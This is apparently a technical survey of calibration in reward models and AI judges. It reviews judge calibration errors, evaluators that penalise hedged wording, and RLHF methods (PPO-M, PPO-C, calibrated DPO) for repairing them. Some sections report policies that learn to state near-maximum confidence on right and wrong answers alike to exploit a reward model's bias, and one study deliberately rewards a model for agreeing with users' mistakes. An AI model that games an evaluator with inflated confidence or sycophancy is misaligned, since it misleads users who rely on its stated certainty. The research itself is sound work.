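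Benchmark accuracy is a rough guide to which reward models are well calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where they must pick the best of four responses. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was stronger for safety and for spotting off-topic responses than for mathematics and precise instructions. However, the formula given in the paper for each response's probability divides its raw score by the sum of the four scores, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would exponentiate the scores first. Under the paper's formula, adding a constant to all the scores changes the supposed confidence, so the result is weak evidence about score margins.

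The same margin can also mean different things on different prompts. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on people's choices between helpful responses. For each of ten random prompts, they sampled 100 responses from the starting model and compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. On most prompts, the scores differed substantially from the ranks, and the size of the difference varied by prompt.

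Balashankar and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense: a response's calibrated score is the share of the starting model's responses that it beats, with ties counting half. If 100 responses to a prompt were equally good, a reward model with accurate preference probabilities would give them nearly identical scores, but their ranks would still run from 1 to 100. The finding therefore doesn't establish overconfidence, but it does show that score spreads differ between prompts. If some of that variation is error, using one temperature for all prompts can't remove it.

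One remedy is to replace each response's score with the share of sampled responses to the same prompt that score lower. With 100 samples, there is a 95% probability that the estimated shares for all responses to a prompt are within 0.14 of their exact values. Tripling every score would leave the shares unchanged, so the method removes errors of scale, but it also discards any real information about how much better one response is than another.

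The theoretical case that reward models become overconfident is thus stronger than the evidence from these measurements. A direct test would compare $\sigma(\Delta)$ with the share of people who prefer the response, and none of the three does this.

### Four ways to read a judge's confidence

An AI judge that compares responses A and B offers several possible confidence values. One can compare the scores, or logits, that it assigns to the tokens "A" and "B" just before its verdict:

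$$p(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}.$$

One can also estimate a judge's confidence by asking it to give a number, or by running it ten times and counting the votes for each verdict. Vote counts measure consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time appears certain. A linear probe instead uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict is right.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the first three methods on JudgeBench with 14 judges, though token probabilities were available for only some of them. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. The table gives the judge's accuracy when it stated its confidence as a number, then the ECE for each method.

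| Judge | Accuracy | Stated number | Ten votes | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The judges' confidence generally exceeded their accuracy, and the gap was largest for weaker judges. Repeated voting costs ten times as much as using stated confidence, but it gave a higher expected calibration error (ECE) for nine of the 14 judges.

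Strict scoring may explain the accuracies below 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. JudgeBench's official procedure shows the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed, and combines the verdicts. If a judge has to be right in both orders, one that always picks the first response gets no credit. Tian, Han and colleagues probably used this stricter scoring, since their accuracy for GPT-4o, 50% to 51%, matches the benchmark's published figure of 51%. If so, part of the reported ECE may come from comparing confidence in a single verdict with accuracy over two.

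*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller calibration errors on a larger, 620-pair version of JudgeBench. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.145 for the paper's Llama 70B judge, less than a third of the figure above. The paper's judges reasoned before giving a verdict, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

Radharapu and colleagues mainly wanted to test linear probes. They recorded a judge's activations at the last token of its output and fitted a linear predictor of whether the verdict was correct, using the Brier score as the loss. The training data came from PPE, which has about 12,700 pairs with objectively correct answers and 10,200 with human preferences. They tested eight judges, some prompted and others fine-tuned for judging. These are the ECEs for the prompted Llama 70B judge:

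| Question set | Stated number | Ten votes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it takes about a tenth as much compute as voting. But for a Qwen 32B judge, voting was slightly better calibrated on human preferences (0.065 against 0.077, where lower is better).

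On RewardBench, an easier benchmark that the probe had not seen in training, the probe was too cautious and usually did worse than the judges' stated confidence. Stated confidence did well there mainly because the judges were usually right, and a judge that always reports high confidence looks well calibrated on easy questions. For example, the stated confidence of a fine-tuned Llama 8B judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench.

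The probe also had an advantage, since it was trained on thousands of labelled verdicts while the other methods used none. Agnihotri and Kapoor made a more even comparison by giving every method the same labels. They tested two forms of a judge with about 27 billion parameters. In the first, confidence came from token probabilities. The second, which they call a decision model, had a separate output layer and additional training in making decisions. With 100 labels each, their ECEs on PPE were almost identical, at 0.059 and 0.058. The labels had corrected the scale of both forms' confidence scores, but the decision model was still better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.809 compared with 0.709.

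The Platt fit also indicates how extreme the token probabilities were. On mathematics answers, the fitted values were $a=0.718$ and $b=-0.799$, which turn a raw probability of 90% into 69%. In a separate test where the judge assessed individual steps in mathematical solutions, calibrating on 100 labelled solutions cut the ECE from 0.211 to 0.015 and left the AUROC at 0.940. A judge's overconfidence can therefore be largely an error of scale, which a few labels can correct, at least on data like those used for the fit.

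### Calibrating judges to human disagreement

Many comparisons, such as which of two poems is better, have no correct verdict to check a judge's confidence against. Li and colleagues argue that the judge should then output the share of people in a chosen population who prefer each response. If 70% prefer A, the calibrated output is 0.7, and a judge that outputs 1 is overconfident even though it has picked the majority's favourite. Its expected Brier score is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for a judge that outputs 0.7.

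Existing judges mostly learn from single verdicts or majority labels, which discard this information. Li and colleagues trained two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to state the share as a number. They compared two ways of spending a budget of 50,000 labels. The first used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and taught the judge by supervised fine-tuning to write the average. The second used 50,000 prompts with one label each, and trained the judge by reinforcement learning with the reward

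$$R = 1-(p-y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the judge's number and $y$ is 1 or 0 according to which response the rater preferred. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so it favours reporting the true share even though the judge never sees more than one label for a pair.

The table compares these judges with untrained versions on 1,000 new prompts, each labeled by ten raters. In each cell, the first number is the ECE and the second is the mean squared distance from the share of the ten raters.

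| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.118 / 0.126 | 0.185 / 0.182 |
| Ten votes | 0.140 / 0.125 | 0.217 / 0.192 |
| Token probability | 0.129 / 0.116 | 0.210 / 0.178 |
| Token probability with temperature scaling | 0.083 / 0.084 | 0.153 / 0.117 |
| Fine-tuning, ten labels per prompt | 0.097 / 0.097 | 0.134 / 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, one label per prompt | 0.088 / 0.076 | 0.102 / 0.089 |

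Reinforcement learning came closest to the raters' shares for both models, but for Gemma, temperature scaling achieved a slightly lower ECE with far less computation. The extra training therefore mainly helped the judge recognise which comparisons divide people. Li and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning to the greater variety of prompts. This fits the example of the 1,000 similar pairs, where single labels were enough as long as the network could not fit each one separately.

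Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. When Qwen stated its confidence without this training, its verdict stayed the same for only 50% of pairs after the order was reversed. After reinforcement learning, it stayed the same for 90%. A judge that reports 90% confidence in whichever response comes second cannot be calibrated, because it gives the same response a 90% chance of being better in one order and 10% in the other.

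In this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the labels in place of human raters by playing randomly chosen personas, and its disagreements may differ from those of a real population. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three human experts. The Gemma judge trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Because this test measured agreement with the majority's choice, it doesn't show whether the judge's probabilities match how people's preferences split.

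## Evaluators that prefer confident wording, and the policies trained on them

An evaluator with well-calibrated probabilities can still score a response higher because it sounds sure. Human raters show a mild form of this preference, mainly as a dislike of hedging, and many AI judges and reward models show a stronger one. Leng and colleagues trained policies on a reward model with this preference and on a version they had taught to favour high confidence only for good responses. One policy trained on the original model came to state almost maximum confidence for every answer, right or wrong, but only when some of its training prompts asked for a confidence level.

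### How human raters respond to hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* examines phrases of doubt and certainty in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Certainty markers, such as "I'm certain", appeared in 2.95% of rejected responses and 2.72% of chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose plain text about 9% more often than either hedged text or text with a certainty marker. They chose text with a certainty marker about 8% more often than hedged text. Raters therefore seemed to dislike doubt, but they did not prefer emphatic certainty to plain text.

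Plain wording already sounds confident, however, so a policy can sound sure just by leaving out hedges. The same researchers asked 25 people to play a trivia game about capital cities with an AI agent's help. The players saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings with a certainty marker. After a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

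The dataset counts do not prove that raters reject responses for hedging, because models may hedge more when they don't know the answer, and raters may reject those responses for being worse. When the researchers asked nine models to express their certainty or explain their reasoning, 32% of the answers with hedges were right, compared with 53% of those with certainty markers.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) deliberately varies the assertiveness of responses. Annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also influenced how they marked errors, so they could miss a mistake in a confident response. Their overall preferences gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency. The study also offers preliminary evidence that RLHF makes responses disproportionately assertive.

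Confident or hedged wording seems to sway people much less when they can check the answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine annotators used reference answers to judge whether models had answered 100 questions correctly. Accuracy was 87.3% for the three who saw plain answers, 87.3% for the three who saw the same answers with certainty markers, and 87.0% for the three who saw them with hedges. The task was also simpler than choosing the better of two responses, where a rater might reasonably favour the plain version of a correct answer because it is more useful. But the result suggests that the bias in preference data comes partly from raters who cannot tell which response is right.

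### AI judges penalise hedges more heavily

The same study tested five AI judges on a much larger scale. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert certainty markers or hedges into existing answers without changing their content, and people checked the results. In one task, the judge decided whether a response was correct, given the question and a reference answer. In the other, it picked the correct response from a pair.

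The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written, and how often it chose correctly from a pair.

| Judge | Accepts a plain correct answer | ... with a certainty marker | ... with a hedge | Chooses correctly, both plain | ... hedge on the correct answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
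| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Llama 3 8B rejected more than half of the hedged correct answers even though the prompt contained the reference answer. It also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged, 87% instead of 47%, so it was treating doubt as a sign of error. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to hedges, but not consistently. GPT-4o was the most robust judge in the pairwise task, yet it accepted 19 percentage points fewer correct answers when they contained hedges. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

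Hedges could even reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8%. This 36-point drop is more than twice the drop for the same judge in the table. A likely reason is that both responses to an ordinary instruction are often acceptable, so wording can more easily decide the winner. If this judge supplied the training reward, a policy could gain more by deleting its hedges than by improving from GPT-3.5 Turbo's level to GPT-4o's.

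Some preference for plain answers is justified, since a needless hedge makes a correct answer less useful. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, specify how an evaluator that can recognise the right answer should rank four versions of a response:

$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C+U) \;\ge\; r(I+U) \;\ge\; r(I).$$

$C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect answer, and $U$ is an added expression of uncertainty, or hedge. A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one, but it should never make a correct answer score below an incorrect one. The judges in the table broke this last condition whenever a hedge made them choose the incorrect answer from a pair.

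### Reward models can exaggerate the raters' preference

*Relying on the Unreliable* also examined the reward model trained on the four preference datasets. The model scored openings such as "I think it's" in answers to a question asking for a country's capital. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings with certainty markers, and −1.86 for hedged openings.

This is the order one would expect from the human data, but the gaps are far larger. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain one. In the datasets, raters preferred plain text only about 9% more often. The reward model thus seems to have both evaluator faults, since it learned a preference for confident wording and greatly exaggerated it. The comparison is rough because the test scored openings without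 an answer, which don't resemble the responses in the training data.

Fein and colleagues tested this reward model and four newer ones on complete answers, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four question sets covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at scoring it above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The fall was 9.4 points for the older model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer ones. The older model had less accuracy to lose because it was already close to guessing on some of these questions.

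Hedging also rarely raised the score of an incorrect answer, although the ranking requires it to. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models, scored the hedged version of an incorrect answer higher on only 2.4% of MMLU questions. One exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which favoured the hedged version 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

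The preference for plain wording also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. The Skywork model scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those where it ranked them wrongly.

### Removing the preference from the activations

To remove this preference, Fein and colleagues recorded the reward model's final-layer activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then removed this component from the activation $h$ of every new response:

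$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

Most reward models compute the score from the final activation with a linear function, $r = w^{\top}h + b$. In that case, the correction changes the score to

$$r' = r - (p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p).$$

The correction requires no retraining. If the reward model penalises hedges, $w^{\top}p$ is negative, so the correction raises a response's score in proportion to how strongly its activation points in the hedging direction.

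The correction lowered the average accuracy penalty from 22.6 points to about zero. It also revealed a pattern that the penalty had hidden: the Skywork model's preference for confident wording now depended on whether it could rank the answers correctly. It scored the plain version of a correct MMLU answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it could, and only 34% of the time when it could not. The correction is still imperfect, since the hedged version scored higher about a third of the time even when the model could rank the answers correctly.

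The correction left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1% but changed which response a reward model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain, at 3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40.

The same method worked less reliably on stated confidence. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured how well the preferred label correlated with whether the model had picked the correct answer. For one Skywork model, based on Qwen3 8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based Skywork model, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. Where a reward model already linked confidence to correctness, removing the directions could remove useful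 information as well as bias.

Fein and colleagues did not train policies on the original or corrected reward models, so their results do not show how much of the preference a policy would learn.

### Why the policy learns to state maximum confidence

To isolate the effect of a stated number, Leng and colleagues used pairs of responses from RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, in which one response is known to be better. They added a prompt that asked for a confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a random number from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3 to each response. This gave four test modes:

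| Test mode | Responses compared | What the score should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Better and worse response, no numbers | The better response |
| Better response with confidence | The better response with a high and a low number | The high number |
| Worse response with confidence | The worse response with a high and a low number | The low number |
| Confidence reversed | The better response with a low number, the worse with a high one | The better response |

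When responses had no confidence scores, the reward models generally picked the better response. When confidence scores were added, the models tended to give higher rewards to responses with high scores than to those with low scores, for better and worse responses alike. When the worse response had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score, they chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores. All the reward models tested, including DPO policies used as reward models, showed some preference for high confidence, but its strength varied. The preference was weaker without the prompt that explained the confidence scale, so the reward models were partly responding to the request for a confidence score.

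Such a preference gives the policy a reason to write a high number whatever it answers. Suppose the reward is the sum of a score $q$ for the answer $y$ and a bonus $b$ that rises with the stated confidence $s$:

$$r(x,y,s) = q(x,y) + b(s).$$

Without a KL penalty, the best choice of $s$ is always 10. With the penalty, the best policy states confidence $s$ after answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(s\mid x,y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x,y)\,e^{\,b(s)/\beta}.$$

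The bonus term doesn't depend on the answer's quality, so it pushes towards high numbers equally for right and wrong answers. Even a small bonus can matter. Suppose the starting model writes 8 four times as often as 10, and the reward model scores 10 higher by just 0.1. At $\beta=0.05$, the odds of 10 over 8 increase by a factor of 7.4, which makes 10 almost twice as likely as 8. At $\beta=0.01$, they increase by a factor of about 22,000. Real training runs stop well before this optimum, and a reward model won't add the same bonus to every response, so actual changes should be smaller.

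### Changing only the reward model

Leng and colleagues tested this explanation by modifying a reward model and training policies on both versions. Their method, PPO-M, uses PPO with a reward model fine-tuned on preference pairs. Each pair has a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, and each response appears once with a high confidence $h$ and once with a low confidence $l$. The fine-tuning loss is

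$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)\Big].$$

The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen responses, and the second trains it to favour low confidence on rejected ones. The researchers drew about 2,500 pairs from each of twelve datasets. Where a dataset included quality scores, they kept only pairs with a clear difference, since training shouldn't favour high confidence on one solution and low confidence on another when both reach the same mathematical answer. The modified reward model distinguished chosen from rejected responses without confidence numbers attached about as well as the original did.

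The control run is called PPO†. PPO† and PPO-M use the same starting model, training algorithm, settings and 20,480 prompts, and differ only in the reward model. A quarter of the single-turn prompts ask for a confidence level. Ordinary PPO uses the original reward model and the same prompts without the requests for confidence. PPO-C, explained below, changes how training calculates the reward.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning. Each cell gives the ECE of its stated confidence, then its accuracy.

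| Question set | Starting model | PPO | PPO† | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 / 12% | 0.884 / 11% | 0.895 / 10% | 0.839 / 12% | 0.803 / 10% |
| SciQ | 0.093 / 87% | 0.068 / 91% | 0.096 / 90% | 0.027 / 90% | 0.032 / 91% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 / 72% | 0.173 / 76% | 0.222 / 77% | 0.121 / 77% | 0.046 / 77% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 / 41% | 0.425 / 47% | 0.548 / 44% | 0.399 / 47% | 0.349 / 45% |
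| Object counting | 0.505 / 48% | 0.508 / 49% | 0.497 / 50% | 0.479 / 51% | 0.441 / 51% |
| Professional subjects in MMLU | 0.431 / 48% | 0.408 / 50% | 0.495 / 50% | 0.385 / 50% | 0.332 / 48% |

PPO-M had a lower ECE than PPO† on all six question sets, with similar accuracy. The difference in ECE was 0.10 on CommonsenseQA and 0.15 on TruthfulQA. A Mistral 7B policy also had a lower ECE with the modified reward model on all six sets. When answers included written reasoning, PPO-M reduced Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points.

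Adding a policy's accuracy to its ECE gives an estimate of its average stated confidence. The estimate is exact if the policy is overconfident at every confidence level and too high otherwise. For PPO†, the sum is between 0.99 and 1.00 on every question set, so the policy was writing 10 almost every time. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For PPO-M, the sum ranges from 0.87 to 0.98.

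The policy's stated confidence fell when the researchers changed the reward model and kept the starting model, prompts and algorithm the same. This is strong evidence that a reward model's preference for high confidence can make a policy state high confidence.

### What the experiment leaves uncertain

Leng and colleagues' table only partly supports their summary claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. For Llama with direct answers, ordinary PPO lowered ECE relative to the starting model on four of the six question sets. Estimated average confidence rose on all six, but by at most two percentage points, while accuracy rose by about five points on CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA. For Mistral, ordinary PPO raised ECE on five of the six sets, but always by less than 0.02.

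The large increase in confidence came when the training prompts asked the policy to state its confidence. PPO and PPO† used the same biased reward model, but only PPO† used these prompts. On TruthfulQA, the estimated average confidence was 0.89 after PPO and 0.99 after PPO†. A reward model can reinforce a high number only if the policy writes one, so a bias towards high numbers may have little effect if most of a developer's training prompts don't ask for confidence. A bias against hedging could matter more, because hedges appear in ordinary responses and the reward model scores them all.

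Some evidence suggests that training on evaluators that prefer confident wording makes policies hedge less, but it comes from uncontrolled comparisons. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 wrote more hedges than certainty markers, while the version trained with RLHF did the opposite. The pretrained and RLHF versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way. No experiment described here has changed only how a reward model scores hedging and then measured how often the trained policy hedges.

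In the controlled experiment, the Mistral policy's confidence rose less than the Llama policy's. Its estimated average on TruthfulQA rose from 0.90 to about 0.92 after PPO†. The Mistral run used a KL penalty five times as strong and a learning rate one-fifth as high. Both differences should slow the drift towards high confidence, but the two runs also used different starting models and reward models, so it is impossible to tell from them which factor mattered.

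#### A lower number or a more informative one

Much of PPO-M's improvement could come from the policy stating its confidence as 9 instead of 10. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's ECE was 0.10 lower with PPO-M than with PPO†, which is the drop that would result if the policy made this change on every answer. Leng and colleagues also found that, on TruthfulQA, the ordinary PPO policy favoured 10 and the PPO-M policy favoured 9. This may be because the reward model's fine-tuning data counted every number from 7 to 10 as high confidence, and so didn't train the model to score 10 above 9.

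A policy that states a confidence of 9 after every answer looks well calibrated on any question set where it is right about 90% of the time. The Mistral PPO-M policy answered 88.8% of SciQ's science questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.51. If it had written 9 after every answer, its ECE would have been 0.012 and its AUROC 0.50.

The AUROC results are mixed overall. Compared with PPO†, PPO-M raised Llama's AUROC on five of the six question sets, most clearly on SciQ, from 0.50 to 0.61. It lowered AUROC for Mistral's direct answers on five of the six, sometimes only slightly. When Mistral reasoned first, however, PPO-M raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.60 on GSM8K and from 0.57 to 0.66 on SciQ. Changing the reward model reliably lowered the policies' stated confidence but did not always make it more informative.

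#### A new preference instead of a neutral evaluator

PPO-M removes the reward model's bias toward confident wording, but it also trains the model to score poor responses higher when they express low confidence. The comparison with PPO† therefore doesn't separate these two effects. A cleaner test would include a reward model whose scores don't depend on stated confidence.

The new preference does not reward calibrated confidence either. Suppose the modified reward model adds $b(s)$ to the score of a good response and subtracts $b(s)$ from that of a bad one, where $b$ rises with confidence. A policy whose response has a chance $p$ of being good then has an expected bonus of

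$$p\,b(s) - (1-p)\,b(s) = (2p-1)\,b(s).$$

When a response has probability $p$ of being good, the best choice is to state the highest confidence allowed if $p$ is above one half and the lowest if it is below. A response with a 60% chance of being good should therefore receive the same stated confidence as one with a 99% chance. Only a proper scoring rule would make stating $p$ itself the best choice.

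PPO-C comes closer to a neutral evaluator. It removes the stated confidence from the response before the original reward model scores it, then adjusts the resulting score $\hat r$ according to

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores, and $w$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose $w=2$ and a response scores one point above average. Stating 10 out of 10 adds 1 to its reward, while stating 2 subtracts 0.6. If the response scores one point below average, stating 10 costs 1 and stating 2 earns 0.6.

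This formula is also linear in $s$, so it too favours the extremes. It assumes that a response with an above-average score deserves high confidence. But Balashankar and colleagues found that reward scores are not comparable between prompts. A wrong answer to one prompt may therefore score above the overall average, and a right answer to another may score below it.

The PPO-C result with the smallest adjustment, $w=0.5$, is the most useful for separating the two effects. The prompts still asked for confidence, but the reward model's input did not include the number. ECE was 0.155 on CommonsenseQA and 0.443 on TruthfulQA, far below PPO†'s 0.222 and 0.548 and close to ordinary PPO's. On every question set, the estimated average confidence was within three percentage points of the starting model's. Leaving the number out of the reward model's input seems to have prevented most of the increase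 in confidence. A run with $w=0$ would have confirmed this.

Larger adjustments lowered ECE further on most question sets but slightly reduced general performance. As $w$ rose from 0.5 to 2, the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests, fell from 14.7 to 13.7. PPO-M reduced performance only a little, scoring 14.1 on the same benchmark compared with 14.6 for ordinary PPO.

#### How robust the repair is

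The fix depended on details of the reward model's training. When Leng and colleagues combined the PPO-M loss with the ordinary preference loss, Llama's ECE was 0.229 on CommonsenseQA and 0.501 on TruthfulQA, much closer to the values for PPO† than to those for PPO-M. On several question sets, using PPO-M and PPO-C together also worked less well than using either alone.

The main results have no error bars and cover one Llama and one Mistral model, with seven to eight billion parameters. The main contrast has the same direction in both models and on all six question sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The results don't show how large the effect would be in a modern commercial model, whose developers may use several evaluators and train on far more prompts.

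### Calibrated DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to repair, so Leng and colleagues added the confidence comparisons to the policy's own loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{CDPO}} = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + w\,L_{\mathrm{conf}}.$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{conf}}$ has the same form as the PPO-M loss but uses the policy's implicit reward, so training directly encourages the policy to write a high confidence score after a chosen response and a low score after a rejected one.

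The researchers started from a Mistral DPO policy and trained one version with the confidence comparisons and another on the same preference pairs without them. Extra preference training alone reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.116, and adding the confidence comparisons reduced it to 0.051. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.291, 0.212 and 0.104. About half of the CommonsenseQA improvement therefore came from the extra training, and a comparison with only the starting policy would have wrongly attributed it to the confidence comparisons.

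On SciQ, calibrated DPO had a worse ECE than the version without confidence comparisons (0.097 versus 0.015) but a better AUROC (0.72 versus 0.52), meaning its stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

Calibrated DPO improved AUROC more consistently than PPO-M did, perhaps because the policy learned from explicit examples instead of finding the right confidence scores by trial and error. But it provides less evidence about how a faulty evaluator affects a policy, because those examples show the desired behaviour directly.

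### Rewarding agreement and certainty words

In the more recent *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding it for agreeing with users' mistakes and for sounding certain. The trivia prompts suggested a wrong answer, and the policy earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing and earned 0.2 for doing neither. It could also earn up to 0.5 for using words from a list that included "certainly" and "definitely". For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy of the model on correct answers to the same questions.

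The experiment did not find a collapse in calibration, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. The sycophantic policy's ECE did not differ significantly from either of the others ($p=0.38$ and $p=0.41$). The 95% confidence intervals were about 0.05 wide, roughly eight times the larger difference, so the test could have missed a modest effect. After a correction fitted to 200 labelled questions, ECE was lower for the sycophantic policy (0.042) than for the original model (0.060).

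The training signal may have been too weak to teach much. In a check before training, the model corrected the user's mistake in two of three sampled responses. GRPO compared only four responses per prompt. If the policy disagreed with the user in all four, each lost one point, so the agreement reward gave it nothing to learn from. The bonus for certainty was also smaller than its maximum suggests, because each of the eleven entries on the list earned about 0.09 and a response needed to use six of them to reach the limit.

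Sahoo also measured a different kind of confidence from the one the bonus rewarded. The bonus applied to the words in the policy's responses, but the ECE came from the probabilities the policy assigned to the options A to D. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that rewarding confident wording makes answer probabilities overconfident, and it does not show whether the reward made the policy sound more certain.

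## How overconfident scores narrow a policy's answers

Scores that are too extreme can change a policy's answer probabilities as well as its wording, until the policy gives the same answer on almost every attempt. The size of this effect depends on the reward model's calibration, the strength of the KL penalty and the training algorithm. If the penalty is weak, even training with a perfectly calibrated reward model can make the policy give the same answer almost every time.

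### From reward differences to answer probabilities

The penalised objective has an exact solution, for which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. For a single prompt, divide the objective by $\beta$ and rearrange:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

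Here $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one, and it doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL term is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$.

For any two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

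Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer. At $\beta=1$, the policy's final odds are therefore its starting odds multiplied by the reward model's odds.

Suppose the starting policy gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the odds of the first are 1.5, and 70% of people prefer the first. A calibrated reward model assigns that preference odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Training multiplies the policy's odds by this number, giving 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, so the trained policy gives the first answer with probability 0.78. An overconfident reward model that assigns the preference a probability of 95% has odds of 19, and the policy trained on it gives the first answer with probability 0.97. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, so the difference comes entirely from miscalibration.

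At $\beta=0.1$, the reward difference counts ten times as much. Even the calibrated reward model multiplies the odds by about 4,800 and gives the first answer a probability above 0.999, so the overconfident one can add almost nothing. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that at a $\beta$ of 0.001 the policy has effectively one solution left.

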